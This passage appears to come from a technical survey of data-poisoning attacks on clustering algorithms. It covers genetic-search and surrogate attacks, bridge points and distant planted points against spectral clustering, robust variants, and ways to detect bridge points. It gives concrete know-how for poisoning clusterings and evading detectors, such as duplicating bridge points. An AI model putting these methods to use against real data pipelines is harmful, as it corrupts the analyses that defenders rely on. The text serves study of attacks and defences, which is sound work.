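This genetic algorithm adds a single mask per round to save queries, whereas genetic algorithms usually score a large population each round. The selection step favours good masks only slightly. Because the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, a mask that destroys the clustering completely is only about 2.7 (e) times as likely to be picked as one that has no effect.

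The penalty also has little influence in the main tests, where λ = 1/(255 · n · d). At most 30% of the samples are altered and no change is above 1, so the penalty never exceeds about 0.001 and affects only the choice between masks that do almost the same damage.

Because this search converges slowly, Cinà and colleagues added a direction rule. The attacker averages the samples in each of the victim and target clusters, then changes each value only in the direction from the victim's average to the target's. If the target images are brighter on average at some pixel, the attack may brighten that pixel but not darken it. The rule can exclude the best mask, but it makes the search faster and less dependent on its settings. With this rule, they used 110 queries per attack.

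Much of the damage may come from this rule rather than from the search. An attacker could shift every chosen sample by δ in the permitted direction without searching, but Cinà and colleagues don't report how well that would work.

### What does the convergence proof guarantee?

Cinà and colleagues prove that their algorithm "almost surely reaches a global optimum". The proof requires that mutation can eventually turn any mask into any other, that every earlier mask has some chance of being picked, and that the search never discards the best one. Guessing random masks forever would also reach a global optimum under such conditions.

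The theorem doesn't limit how many queries the search may need. Even if each pixel of a single 28 × 28 image could only stay the same or change by δ, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible masks. The proof therefore doesn't show how good the result is after 110 queries. Cinà and colleagues plot the score against the number of queries, and the score levels off fairly early, but a search can stop improving far from the optimum.

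The proof also assumes that a mask always gets the same score. K-means++ can return different clusters for the same data, so the winning mask may have scored well partly by chance.

### Tests on clothing, photographs and newsgroup posts

Cinà and colleagues took 800 ankle boots and 800 shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. They altered between 1% and 60% of the boots, always those closest to the average shirt, and limited the change to each pixel to a maximum that varied from 0.05 to 1, where 1 is the full range. Ward linkage, k-means++ and spectral clustering all lost accuracy steadily as the attack grew.

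Part of this decline comes from the altered images. If altered boots join the shirt cluster and no other image moves, AMI still falls to 0.76 when 10% of the boots move, 0.49 at 30%, and 0.24 at 60%. The results therefore don't show how many other images the attack causes to change clusters.

The second test used 1,600 colour photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars from CIFAR-10. The attack altered the features that a neural network, ResNet-50, had computed from the photographs, moving aeroplanes and then frogs towards the cars. It again did significant damage to all three algorithms. Cinà and colleagues then reconstructed images to match the altered features, as an illustration, but they don't report clustering those images. A real attacker would have to produce such images, just as a malware writer has to turn feature values into a program.

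For text, they took 1,400 posts about baseball and gun politics from the 20 Newsgroups collection and reduced each to 80 features. They left out hierarchical clustering, which grouped these posts poorly even without an attack, and tested two ensembles. One ran k-means 20 times from random centres, and the other ran spectral clustering with three different similarity measures. Each kept the result with the best silhouette score, which rewards compact and well-separated clusters. The attack significantly reduced the accuracy of both ensembles. Because neither ensemble combines its clusterings, the test gives little evidence about methods that take a vote.

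K-means++ held up better than spectral clustering on the clothing images, and the gap was wider on the photographs. On text, the spectral ensemble seemed to benefit from its extra runs when the changes were small, but k-means++ again held up better under stronger attacks. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a transformation that improves accuracy need not improve robustness. Moving some points can also shift the spectral coordinates of the others, which would fit this result. But the search converged more slowly against k-means++, so some of that algorithm's apparent advantage may exist only because the search had not finished after 110 queries.

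Changing the score that guides the search made no substantial difference. AMI, the adjusted Rand index and d_c all led to similar damage.

In another test, the attacker couldn't see the defender's data. Cinà and colleagues drew two random sets of 1,600 clothing images, then used one to prepare the altered images and the other to measure the damage. The attack still lowered AMI, so an attacker with only a substitute dataset can do some harm. They don't say whether the altered images replaced some of the defender's images or were added to them, which would affect the result.

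The altered images also reduced the accuracy of supervised classifiers, and larger changes reduced it further. Cinà and colleagues made the images to attack k-means++, then tested them on support vector machines, random forests and a neural network, all trained on 60,000 labelled images. Because the classifiers were already trained, this was a test of misleading inputs, not poisoning.

### One altered image

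Cinà and colleagues compared their genetic method with the spill-over attack by running their method against Ward linkage on the same pairs of digits and letting it alter only one image. The table gives the number of misclustered images. The limit is the largest change to a pixel that the spill-over attack permitted, and the results for the genetic method are means and standard deviations over 20 runs.

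| Digits | Spill-over | Genetic, half the limit | Genetic, same limit | Genetic, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 2 | 2 | 12.0 ± 0.0 | 12.0 ± 0.0 | 14.3 ± 2.4 |
| MNIST, 4 and 1 | 11 | 9.1 ± 0.4 | 12.0 ± 4.5 | 14.6 ± 4.5 |
| UCI, 8 and 9 | 21 | 21 ± 0.0 | 21 ± 0.0 | 21 ± 0.0 |
| UCI, 4 and 1 | 24 | 24 ± 0.0 | 24 ± 0.0 | 24 ± 0.0 |

The genetic search's clearest improvement is on the 3s and 2s, where it found a group of about a dozen images that the spill-over search had missed. For the 4s and 1s, the 11 comes from an attack with a limit and the 14.6 from one without. Under the same limit the average is 12.0, which is no real improvement given how much the runs vary. That variation also shows that the convergence proof means little in practice, because runs that had all reached the global optimum should have agreed.

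On the UCI digits, both methods misclustered the same number of images in every run. This fits the explanation that when two merges are nearly tied, any change that switches which one Ward linkage chooses moves the same whole group of images.

The genetic attack caused k-means++ to miscluster 2 points in the wheat data and 5 in the hand-posture data, matching the spill-over results. It needed to change only three of seven features for the wheat and one of nine for the postures.

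Cinà and colleagues conclude that their changes are harder to detect because they affect fewer values. With the 3s and 2s, their attack altered about 30 pixels instead of 413 under the same limit. But with the 4s and 1s, the search changed fewer pixels by larger amounts, which raised the total change, measured as ordinary distance, from 585 to 783 under the same limit. A few strongly altered pixels could fail the outlier test that the spill-over attack was built to pass. Cinà and colleagues kept pixel values within the permitted range but didn't apply that test to their images.

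### Sonic: avoiding the cost of reclustering

Each query requires clustering the whole dataset again. A dataset of 4,000 samples has about 8 million pairs, so an algorithm that compares every pair computes about 880 million distances over 110 queries. If the attacker alters 1% of the samples, nearly all of these calculations are repeats, because 98% of the pairs contain no altered sample and their distances never change.

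Villani and colleagues built Sonic to avoid this repetition. Sonic attacks a surrogate, an algorithm that stands in for the defender's and can process new points without starting again. For HDBSCAN\*, the surrogate is FISHDBC, which Dell'Amico (2019) designed for data that arrive gradually.

HDBSCAN\* gets its hierarchy from a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total mutual reachability distance. FISHDBC keeps an approximation of this tree. When a point arrives, the algorithm searches for its neighbours in a layered index, starting in a top layer with few points and moving down into fuller ones. Every distance it computes during the search becomes a candidate link and may update a core distance. FISHDBC then combines the candidates with the old tree's links and keeps the shortest set that connects the points.

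Dell'Amico proves that FISHDBC's result is a valid HDBSCAN\* clustering of the same data with every uncomputed distance set to infinity. A setting called *ef* controls how thorough the search is, and Sonic sets it to 50. At that setting, FISHDBC was at least as accurate as HDBSCAN\* on the clean data that Villani and colleagues used. Its AMI with the true classes was 0.994 on MNIST, against 0.959 for HDBSCAN\*, and 0.811 on CIFAR-10, against 0.765. The two algorithms scored equally on the other two datasets.

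Sonic runs FISHDBC once on the samples that the attacker doesn't control and saves the result. To score a mask, it copies the saved state, adds the altered samples and checks the resulting clusters. Its genetic search is similar to that of Cinà and colleagues and also runs for 110 rounds. However, mutation moves a sample towards a nearby sample in the attacked clusters, which encourages merging.

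| Dataset | Speed-up with 1% of samples altered | Speed-up with 10% altered |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27 times | 8 to 10 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 times | 22 times |

These figures compare Sonic with the same kind of genetic attack run directly on HDBSCAN\*. Sonic's advantage shrinks as the attacker alters more samples, because FISHDBC must reinsert them all for every mask. In tests on artificial data, Sonic had no advantage with fewer than about 500 samples or 200 features. The tests used at most 5,000 samples, so they don't show how the attack would perform on millions.

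On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, altering more samples did more harm than altering a few samples strongly. The journal article names δ, the limit on the strength of the alterations, as the more influential limit, but its own explanation and the preprint by Villani and colleagues both indicate that the number of samples matters more. This would be expected if the altered samples act as bridge points, since it takes enough of them to fill the gap between clusters.

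The published objective is poorly scaled. It adds 0.1 for every altered value, so altering more than ten values would raise the objective by more than a drop in AMI from 1 to 0 could lower it. Villani and colleagues probably divided the count by some number before adding it.

Sonic assumes a more knowledgeable attacker than the attack by Cinà and colleagues does. Sonic's attacker knows the internals of the defender's algorithm, has all the data, and uses both to build the surrogate, so they don't have to query the defender.

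### Do the same points work against another algorithm?

An attack transfers if it also harms an algorithm that the attacker didn't prepare it for. Villani and colleagues tested this on 4,000 MNIST images of 0s and 4s and on about 2,300 newsgroup posts on four topics. The table gives AMI after an attack that Sonic generated using a surrogate for HDBSCAN\*. The values in brackets are AMI after attacking each algorithm directly, calculated from the differences Villani and colleagues report. DBSCAN\* is a variant of DBSCAN that treats border points as noise. The attacker could change a value by up to 0.2 in the smaller attack on each dataset and by up to 0.5 in the larger.

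| Defender's algorithm | MNIST, 1% altered | MNIST, 10% altered | Posts, 5% altered | Posts, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.69) | 0.49 (0.49) |
| DBSCAN\* | 0.07 (0.07) | 0.07 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.22) |
| Single linkage | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.22) |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.69 (0.63) | 0.86 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.75) |
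| Average linkage | 0.99 (0.96) | 0.69 (0.66) | 0.77 (0.78) | 0.63 (0.57) |
| Ward linkage | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.93 (0.58) |

Using the surrogate did not make the attack on HDBSCAN\* itself any less effective. The damage also extended far beyond the altered images. AMI fell to 0.15, but if the clean clusters contained 2,000 images each and only the 40 altered images had switched, it would have fallen only to 0.93.

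The other linkages (complete, average and Ward) resisted much better on MNIST. If all 400 altered images switched cluster and nothing else changed, AMI would be 0.61. All three linkages stayed above that value even under direct attack, so the altered images switching cluster could explain these results on their own.

On the posts, however, the transferred attack barely affected Ward linkage, but the direct attack reduced AMI to 0.58. With four equal clusters, AMI would be about 0.85 if only the altered tenth of the posts switched clusters, so the direct attack must have moved unaltered posts as well. A defender who tested Ward linkage only with attacks made for HDBSCAN\* would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Villani and colleagues likewise call for attack strategies designed for each algorithm.

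The choice of surrogate also matters. When Sonic prepared its attack with a surrogate for DBSCAN\* or single linkage, HDBSCAN\* kept an AMI of 0.96 on the posts under both budgets. This is probably because these two algorithms are too easy to break. Their scores are almost the same for every budget and surrogate tested, so nearly any mask probably brings them to their lowest value. A stronger mask would then not lower the score further, and the penalty favours masks that change less. Villani and colleagues report no test with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the damage to single linkage and DBSCAN\* requires an attack.

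The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) similarly reports that poisoning a classifier works better when the surrogate is about as complex as the target.

Attacks transferred perfectly in an older experiment, but under conditions very favorable to the attacker. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, used a genetic search to alter images of 1s and 4s from the UCI digits. They prepared 25 images against each of four algorithms: k-means, complete linkage, Ward linkage and a Gaussian mixture model. Every image fooled all four. But the search could add up to 40 to pixels whose values run only from 0 to 16, so an altered image could be far outside the range of real ones. Chhabra and colleagues say a lower limit might reduce transfer. They counted only whether the altered images switched clusters, not whether they caused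 other images to switch.

The example with artificial data does show how many unaltered points changed cluster. The attack altered 50 of 5,000 points under k-means, and the reported d_c of 730.87 corresponds to exactly 54 points changing cluster. All 50 altered points switched, so the attack caused four unaltered points to switch too.

### Surrogates that have gradients

If the defender's algorithm has no useful gradient, an attacker can prepare the attack on a neural network that has one and hope that it transfers. The network can be very different from the defender's algorithm. *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means* (2023) used a network trained on labelled handwritten digits to prepare images of clothing that mislead k-means.

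Recent attacks rely more on transfer than on queries. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* considers an attacker who can't access the defender's neural network and instead trains a surrogate on similar data. The attacker adds a small trigger pattern to a few training images. The poisoned network is meant to cluster ordinary images normally and fail only on images with the trigger, so a successful attack wouldn't merge clusters of clean images.

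*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) applies the idea to networks of people or other linked items, where the task is to find groups with many links among their members. Its attack makes small changes to the graph. The surrogate is a neural network trained to minimise the normalised cut, which measures how many links a division cuts relative to the size of the groups. The attack also worked against other neural methods for finding communities.

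## Is spectral clustering harder to poison?

A thin bridge that defeats single linkage has little effect on spectral clustering, but two points planted far from the data can be enough to merge real groups. Spectral clustering compares the total weight of the links that a division cuts with the total weight of the links on each side. One extra link between two large groups hardly changes that comparison. Separating a tiny group with almost no outside links cuts very little weight, so the algorithm may split off the planted points and leave the real groups together.

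### What the eigenvectors measure

Let w_ij be the weight of the link between points i and j in the defender's similarity graph. Von Luxburg describes several ways to build this graph. One links every pair with the Gaussian weight w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/2σ²), where the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Another, the nearest-neighbour graph, links each point to a fixed number of its nearest points.

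A point's degree d_i is the total weight of its links, and the volume of a group, vol(A), is the sum of its points' degrees. If cut(A, B) is the total weight of the links between A and B, the normalised cut is

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Finding the division with the smallest normalised cut is NP-hard, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each point a number f_i, subject to Σ d_i f_i = 0, and minimises

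½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)² / Σ_i d_i f_i²

This ratio is small when strongly linked points get similar numbers. The solution is the second eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹W. Its eigenvalue equals the ratio at that solution and is never larger than the smallest normalised cut. The first eigenvector is constant and has eigenvalue 0. Von Luxburg prefers this matrix to the plain Laplacian, D − W, but warns that there is no guarantee of how close the relaxation's result is to the best cut.

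### A thin bridge barely raises the cut

Suppose the clean data consist of two groups of ten points. Every two points in the same group are joined by a link of weight 1, and there are no links between the groups. The attacker inserts one bridge point with a link of weight 1 to one point in each group. If all links of weight 1 have the same length, single linkage now joins everything at the same height at which each group forms.

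Each group has a volume of 91 and the bridge point has a volume of 2. Separating the two real groups cuts one link, whichever side the bridge point is on, so the normalised cut is 1/93 + 1/91, or 0.022. The lowest normalised cut for any division that splits a real group is 0.20. The second eigenvector also separates the groups, since it is positive on one, negative on the other and zero at the bridge point. The second eigenvalue is 0.010 and the third is 0.75.

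Spectral clustering still separates the groups even with ten bridge points, one for each pair of points on opposite sides. The normalised cut between the groups rises to 0.18, but the lowest normalised cut that splits a group is then 0.33. When the defender asks for two clusters, a bridge merges the real groups only if some other division has a lower normalised cut than the one between them. That could happen if one group is narrow in the middle, or if the data contain a third group that is only weakly connected to the others.

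### Two distant points can take a whole cluster

Now the attacker adds two more points, very close to each other and far from everything else. Their link to each other has weight 1, and their links to the other 21 points have a total weight of 0.01. The normalised cut for separating this pair from the rest is 0.01/2.01 plus almost nothing, or about 0.005, which is less than a quarter of the value for separating the real groups. With two clusters, the pair therefore forms one and the real groups merge into the other, much as a distant point can end up with its own centre in k-means.

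With Gaussian weights, the pair only has to be about 4.1σ from every other point. In a dataset of a million points, 6.2σ would be enough if the normalised cut between the real groups stayed the same. An attacker targeting k-means needs more points or much greater distances as the clusters grow, but two points are still enough against spectral clustering and need to be only moderately farther away.

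A single distant point may not work. If the graph has no links from a point to itself, all of that point's links go to other points, so its cut equals its volume and separating it gives a normalized cut of just over 1. But some implementations count each point's similarity to itself, which adds 1 to its volume but not to its cut, so one point is enough. One point is also enough against the unnormalized Laplacian, which corresponds to dividing the cut by the number of points instead of the volume. Von Luxburg notes that this version can return clusters of a single point, and that its eigenvectors are reliable only if their eigenvalues are well below the smallest degree in the graph. A distant point pushes the smallest degree almost to zero.

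Srivastava, Sarkar and Hanasusanto (2019), in *A Robust Spectral Clustering Algorithm for Sub-Gaussian Mixture Models with Outliers*, show the same kind of failure with 300 real points in two round clusters and five outliers. Both k-means++ and a spectral method by Vempala and Wang gave the outliers their own cluster and merged the two real ones. That spectral method projects the data points directly instead of building a similarity graph, so the example doesn't test the version described here.

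The defender can avoid the merger by choosing the number of clusters with the eigengap heuristic, which uses the first large jump in the sorted eigenvalues. With the bridge and the pair present, the eigenvalues begin 0, 0.005, 0.010 and then jump to about 0.75, which suggests three clusters: the pair and the two real groups. A thick bridge could make the heuristic give too few clusters by raising the eigenvalue that separates the real groups until the jump after it disappears.

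### Small eigengaps and sudden changes

In the example, the result changes suddenly as the pair moves away from the data. When the pair is closer than about 3.9σ, the second eigenvector separates the real groups and the third separates the pair. Beyond that distance, the two eigenvectors swap places. *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2019) explains more generally that a division based on the second eigenvector becomes unreliable when a small change in the weights can make the second and third eigenvalues equal.

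The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can turn. If a change H to the matrix leaves a gap δ between the eigenvalues in use and the rest, then

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ ‖H‖/δ

where Θ holds the angles between the old and new spaces spanned by those eigenvectors. A large gap therefore protects the clustering.

For inserted points, the bound can be useless even when they don't stop the method from finding the right groups. The theorem compares matrices of the same size, so both must include the new point. In the bridge example, we can start with the bridge point linked only to the first group, then add its link to the second. For the plain Laplacian, adding that link changes the matrix by 2 in norm, and the gap is at most 1, so the bound is at least 2. The theorem bounds a sine, which is never above 1, so it rules out nothing here, even though the method still finds both groups. *Certifying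 Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018) also criticizes such arguments for not producing explicit conditions for when spectral clustering succeeds.

Huang, Yan and colleagues, in *Spectral Clustering with Perturbed Data*, also found that the standard bound was often useless because the gap was small in some real datasets. They studied division into two clusters and showed that, under certain assumptions, the share of points that change cluster is at most ‖v₂′ − v₂‖², where v₂ and v₂′ are the second eigenvectors before and after the change. For a small change dL in the Laplacian,

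v₂′ − v₂ ≈ Σ_j≠2 [ (v_jᵀ · dL · v₂) / (λ₂ − λ_j) ] · v_j

Each term measures how much the change mixes another eigenvector into the second one. If λ₃ is close to λ₂, the term for v₃ has a small denominator, so even a small change can alter the second eigenvector substantially.

Huang and colleagues tested their bound on three artificial and six real datasets by rounding the data to a few bits. The bound was close to the measured error, and 3 or 4 bits per value were enough to keep the clusters almost unchanged. But they assume the errors are random, have an average of zero and don't depend on the data, whereas an attacker can choose the change that makes the most dangerous term large. They also assume both clusters contain a sizeable share of the points before and after the change, so the bound doesn't cover the attack with a distant pair.

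### How the graph affects the number of attack points

The kernel width determines how many points a bridge needs to have noticeable weight. The table gives the weight of each hop when an attacker spaces points evenly across a gap of 4.

| Kernel width σ | No bridge | 1 point | 3 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
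| 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Halving σ roughly doubles the number of points a bridge needs for the same weight. However, a small σ makes it easier to plant a pair, because the pair can lie closer to the data and still be almost separate.

The bridge also needs more points as the real groups grow. If p points of a group all lie within about σ of each other, their volume grows with p². The weight a dense bridge carries grows with the square of the number of bridge points within σ, so the bridge needs about ten times as many points to have the same effect on groups ten times as large. Under single linkage or DBSCAN with fixed settings, the same bridge would work for groups of any size.

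A nearest-neighbour graph depends only on the order of the distances between points. If each point links to its ten nearest neighbours, two inserted points far from the data can't form a separate piece, because each still links to nine real points. The attacker needs eleven points close together, so that each point's ten nearest neighbours are all in the group. Von Luxburg recommends this kind of graph as a first choice and suggests using on the order of log n neighbours. For a million points that is about 14, so 15 attack points could form a separate piece.

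The mutual version of the graph keeps a link only if each point is among the other's nearest neighbours. A lone bridge point in a wide gap then gets no links, because the real points all have closer neighbours. But a pair of inserted points far from the data is also disconnected from the rest of the graph, so two points are again enough to poison the clustering. Von Luxburg warns that if the graph has more disconnected pieces than the requested number of clusters, the algorithm returns pieces as clusters.

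An attacker may also be able to change the graph's settings. One rule links all points within a distance ε and sets ε to the smallest value that connects the whole graph. Von Luxburg points out that outliers make this value too large. If an attacker puts one point 30 units from the nearest real point, ε rises to 30. If all the real points are within 30 units of each other, they all become linked and the graph no longer shows any groups. People also use this rule to set σ. Srivastava and colleagues instead set σ from a quantile of the distances, which a few extreme points can hardly move.

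### Would robust variants stop these attacks?

Nobody appears to have tested the robust variants of spectral clustering against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Cinà and colleagues attacked only the plain method, which was generally less robust than k-means++. The designers of the robust variants mostly tested them on random noise, so the effect of a deliberate attack has to be inferred from each method's steps.

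*Noise Robust Spectral Clustering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2007) maps the data into a new space where noise points form their own cluster, and reports good results on artificial and real data. *Context-Aware Hypergraph Construction for Robust Spectral Clustering* (2014) observes that the mapping gathers noise points near the origin if they are only weakly linked to each other. Scattered random points are weakly linked, but an attacker can create stronger links by planting points close together.

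Other methods change the measure of similarity. *Path-Based Spectral Clustering* (2017) defines the distance between two points as the longest hop on the path whose longest hop is shortest. This helps with long or curved clusters, but single linkage uses the same quantity, so a bridge that shortens the longest hop also shortens this distance. The paper's guarantees assume a statistical model of the data. Chang and Yeung had already described path-based methods as insufficiently robust to outliers in *Robust Path-Based Spectral Clustering* (2007), and they used robust statistics to modify the similarity.

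#### Deleting suspicious links

Bojchevski, Matkovic and Günnemann, in *Robust Spectral Clustering for Noisy Data*, assume that a small number of links in the graph are wrong. In the simplest version, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of the current graph, which give each point i new coordinates h_i.
2. Score every original link by w_ij‖h_i − h_j‖². The score is high if two linked points lie far apart in the new coordinates.
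3. Delete the links with the highest scores, up to a limit θ, but leave each point with at least m links.
4. Repeat with the remaining graph until the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues stops falling.

This should work well against a thin bridge, whose links connect points that are otherwise far apart in the graph. Bojchevski and colleagues tested something similar by adding false links between the two clusters of a banknote dataset. Plain spectral clustering deteriorated quickly, while their method kept its original quality the longest of the four methods they compared. They added the links directly to the graph, whereas an attacker would have to find points that produce them.

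They also tested the method without added links. Normalised mutual information with the true classes, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.46 to 0.61 on the banknotes and from 0.78 to 0.85 on one set of handwritten digits. On another set of digits it stayed at 0.82.

The same method could make planted groups more dangerous. It searches for the graph that is easiest to divide, and deleting a planted group's outside links makes the graph easier to divide. In the experiments, each point began with links to its 15 nearest neighbours and had to keep at least half of them. A distant group would normally need 16 points to be completely separate. In a group of nine, each point has eight links inside the group, so the method would be allowed to delete all the others. Whether it would do so depends on the rest of the graph.

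#### Adding weak links everywhere

*Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (Zhang and Rohe, 2018) explains a remedy that works in the opposite way, by adding a weak link of weight τ/N between every pair of the N points. A small group then always has substantial outside links relative to its volume. Zhang and Rohe tested the remedy on 37 existing networks, but the calculation is the same for a graph built from features. The table shows the remedy applied to the example with one bridge point and the distant pair, with τ set to the average degree, as in their tests.

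| Division | Normalised cut before | Normalised cut after |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups apart | 0.022 | 0.51 |
| Distant pair apart | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| Cheapest split of a real group | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Dividing the real groups becomes the best-scoring split again. To make cutting off a distant group score better, the attacker would need ten fully linked points, as many as a real group contains. However, the remedy gave mixed results on feature data without an attack. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, a regularised method raised accuracy from 65% to 89% on breast-cancer records but lowered it from 86% to 73% on small images of digits.

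#### Rounding the similarities

Srivastava and colleagues propose another method, Robust-SC, which replaces each Gaussian similarity with 1 (a link) if it is above a threshold and with 0 otherwise. It then uses the eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalues of the resulting table instead of those of a Laplacian. A fully linked group of s points that is separate from the rest has an eigenvalue of s, so large groups come first. In the example, each real group has an eigenvalue of about 10 and the distant pair has one of 2, so the pair doesn't get its own cluster. The method marks points with very few links as outliers.

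Its guarantee allows m outliers from any distribution alongside n real points in r clusters. Let Δ be the smallest distance between cluster centres, s the largest spread of a cluster and n_min the size of the smallest cluster. If Δ is at least 8s√d in d dimensions, then with high probability the relative error in the rounded table is at most

C₁ · r · e^(−Δ²/64s²) + C₂ · r · max{ (log n_min)/n_min, m/n }

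The proof bounds the harm from outliers by counting the table entries they can affect, so it should also cover an attacker who sees the data, provided the threshold and kernel width stay at suitable values. The attacker's influence depends on their share of the data, so a fixed number of points matters less as the dataset grows. But the proof leaves its constants unspecified and requires a large separation, which in two dimensions is 11.3s. That is more than the 10s in the researchers' example of five outliers defeating k-means++.

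Srivastava and colleagues say their method can tolerate many outliers far from the clusters if these are isolated or in small groups, but not if they form a group about as large as a real cluster. It tolerates fewer outliers near the clusters, because each of those can link to a large part of a real cluster.

In the largest test, with 50,000 real points in 50 clusters and 1,000 random outliers, Robust-SC put 99.3% of the real points in the right cluster. It also beat plain spectral clustering on all four real datasets, including one of handwritten digits, where its accuracy was 96% compared with 33%. Those datasets had no added outliers, so the gain shows that the method works better on ordinary data, not that it withstands poisoning.

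More recent work has not closed this gap. *Robust spectral clustering with rank statistics* (2024) notes that comparatively few papers address robustness in spectral clustering. Its method replaces the values in the data matrix with their ranks, which limits the effect of extreme entries. A planted pair doesn't need extreme entries, since its one strong link has the same weight as a link between real neighbours. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) analyses an adversary, but on random graphs, and the adversary may make only changes that should make the groups easier to find.

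## Can a defender detect and remove bridge points?

A bridge point usually lies in a sparse region, because it has to bridge a gap between clusters, and removing it changes the clustering much more than removing an ordinary point does. A defender can measure both differences, but sparsity alone is a weak test. Although trimming catches some points in gaps, an attacker can choose an alteration that looks no more unusual than a tenth of the real data.

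Before anyone published attacks on clustering, Jolliffe, Jones and Morgan (1995) noted in *Identifying Influencial Observations in Hierarchical Cluster-Analysis* that one or two observations can disproportionately affect the result of hierarchical clustering.

### Removing points one at a time

Suppose two dense clusters of 100 points each are 4 apart, and the defender uses single linkage with a cut at height 1.5. An attacker has merged the clusters by inserting two evenly spaced points between them. Removing either bridge point leaves a hop of 2.67, which is longer than the cut allows, so the clusters separate and 10,000 pairs of real points are no longer grouped together. Removing a point from inside a dense cluster normally doesn't change how the other points are grouped.

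The simplest way to use this difference is to remove each point in turn and rerun the clustering, which takes n extra runs for n points. The 33,698 malware logs that Rieck and colleagues clustered in 100 minutes would take more than six years to test this way. With single linkage and a fixed cut height, the defender can use a much faster method, which starts by linking every two points that lie within that height of each other. In one pass through the resulting graph, the defender can then find every point that is the only connection between two parts of a cluster.

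An attacker can defeat both versions by duplicating the bridge points. If there are two points at each of the two locations in the gap, removing any one of the four has no effect, so every point looks harmless. The defender would have to remove both points at one location together. A dataset of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs to try, and a third copy at each location would force the defender to try triples. Copies also make the bridge look less sparse, because each point now has a neighbour at distance zero.

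Under DBSCAN, an attacker can sometimes hide a bridge by adding just one extra point. With minPts = 10 and ε = 1.5, nine attack points can cross a gap of 4, as calculated earlier, but removing any one of them breaks the bridge. If the attacker adds a tenth, removing any single attack point no longer breaks it.

Anderson-Cook, Jang and Kim (2016) write that numerical measures of influence give limited information about which points matter and don't show how those points are related, so they propose graphical methods. A standard network-flow calculation can find the smallest set of points that connects two groups, including any spare copies, but only if the defender already suspects that those groups are separate.

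### Checking each new sample before accepting it

If a collection grows gradually, the defender can also test each sample as it arrives. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems* (Guralnik, Moran and colleagues, 2017) presents such a test for single linkage. The test uses a measure called discrete entropy to compare the dendrogram of the existing samples before and after the new one arrives.

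The measure is based on spanning trees, which connect all n points with n − 1 links. There are nⁿ⁻² possible trees. If M of them could be the shortest one, given the order in which the dendrogram joins the points, the discrete entropy is

DH = (1/n) · log(nⁿ⁻² / M)

A dendrogram with many levels allows few trees, so its entropy is high. If all the points join at once, every tree is allowed and the entropy is zero.

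The four points from the start are at 0, 1, 4 and 5. Of the 16 possible trees, the shortest must link 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, and then use one of the four links between the pairs. So M = 4 and DH = (log 4)/4, or about 0.35. A bridge point at 2.5 lowers the distance of the last join from 3 to 1.5 but doesn't change the order of the joins or the entropy.

The test detects this bridge only if it also ignores low joins. Guralnik and colleagues treat points that join at or below a chosen height δ as if they were in the same place, so that small changes within clusters don't affect the result. With δ = 2, the bridge point merges the two pairs, so the entropy falls from 0.35 to 0. With δ = 1.2, the test misses the bridge. They therefore run the test at several heights in parallel.

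The test is fast. Computing the entropy takes time proportional to the number of points, and updating the single-linkage tree for one new point requires only the old tree and the distances from the new point.

Their simulations used two small datasets with two features each. One had 60 points in two banana-shaped clusters, and the other had 51 points arranged in groups within groups. Each run began with a random 75% of the data, all of it clean. They then added samples one at a time until the dataset was back to its original size. Each added sample was an attack point with probability 25% or 50%, depending on the simulation, and otherwise a genuine point. They used their own reconstruction of the Bridge (Best) attack because they couldn't work out exactly how Biggio and colleagues had implemented it.

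Guralnik and colleagues report that the test worked very well on the nested groups and less well on the bananas, but they call the results preliminary. Their success rate is hard to interpret because it counts every genuine sample the test doesn't flag as a success. When a quarter of the additions are attacks, a detector that never flags anything would still score at least 75% on average. They don't report false alarms and missed attacks separately.

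The method assumes a clean starting collection with a clear hierarchy, and it judges samples one at a time. An attacker can exploit the one-at-a-time judgment with a bridge of several points. In the earlier example with A = {0, 1, 2.2} and B = {6.2, 7.2, 8.2}, the attacker needs points at 3.53 and 4.87. At δ = 1.5, the first point causes no alarm because it only lowers the last join from 4 to 2.67. The second causes an alarm, and rejecting it keeps the clusters apart. But the first point is still in the collection, so a genuine sample that later arrives near 4.87 would complete the bridge and be rejected. A test at δ = 3 would have caught the first point, but testing at more heights also makes false alarms on genuine samples more likely.

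Checking the entropy at each height doesn't reveal distant points, because they don't change how the existing samples join each other. A few distant points can still cause real clusters to merge if the defender cuts the dendrogram into a fixed number of clusters.

### Training a classifier on simulated bridges

Crussell and Kegelmeyer tried to repair data that an attacker had already poisoned. They trained a classifier to recognise bridge apps from several outlier measures, removed the apps it flagged, and checked how well AnDarwin then detected plagiarism.

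Such a classifier needs examples of attack points, which a defender doesn't normally have. Crussell and Kegelmeyer created them by attacking part of their own data. They split the apps into two sets, added bridges to one, and trained the classifier on it. They then tested the classifier on the other set, which had its own bridges. The number of merges in the training set represented the defender's guess about the scale of the attack.

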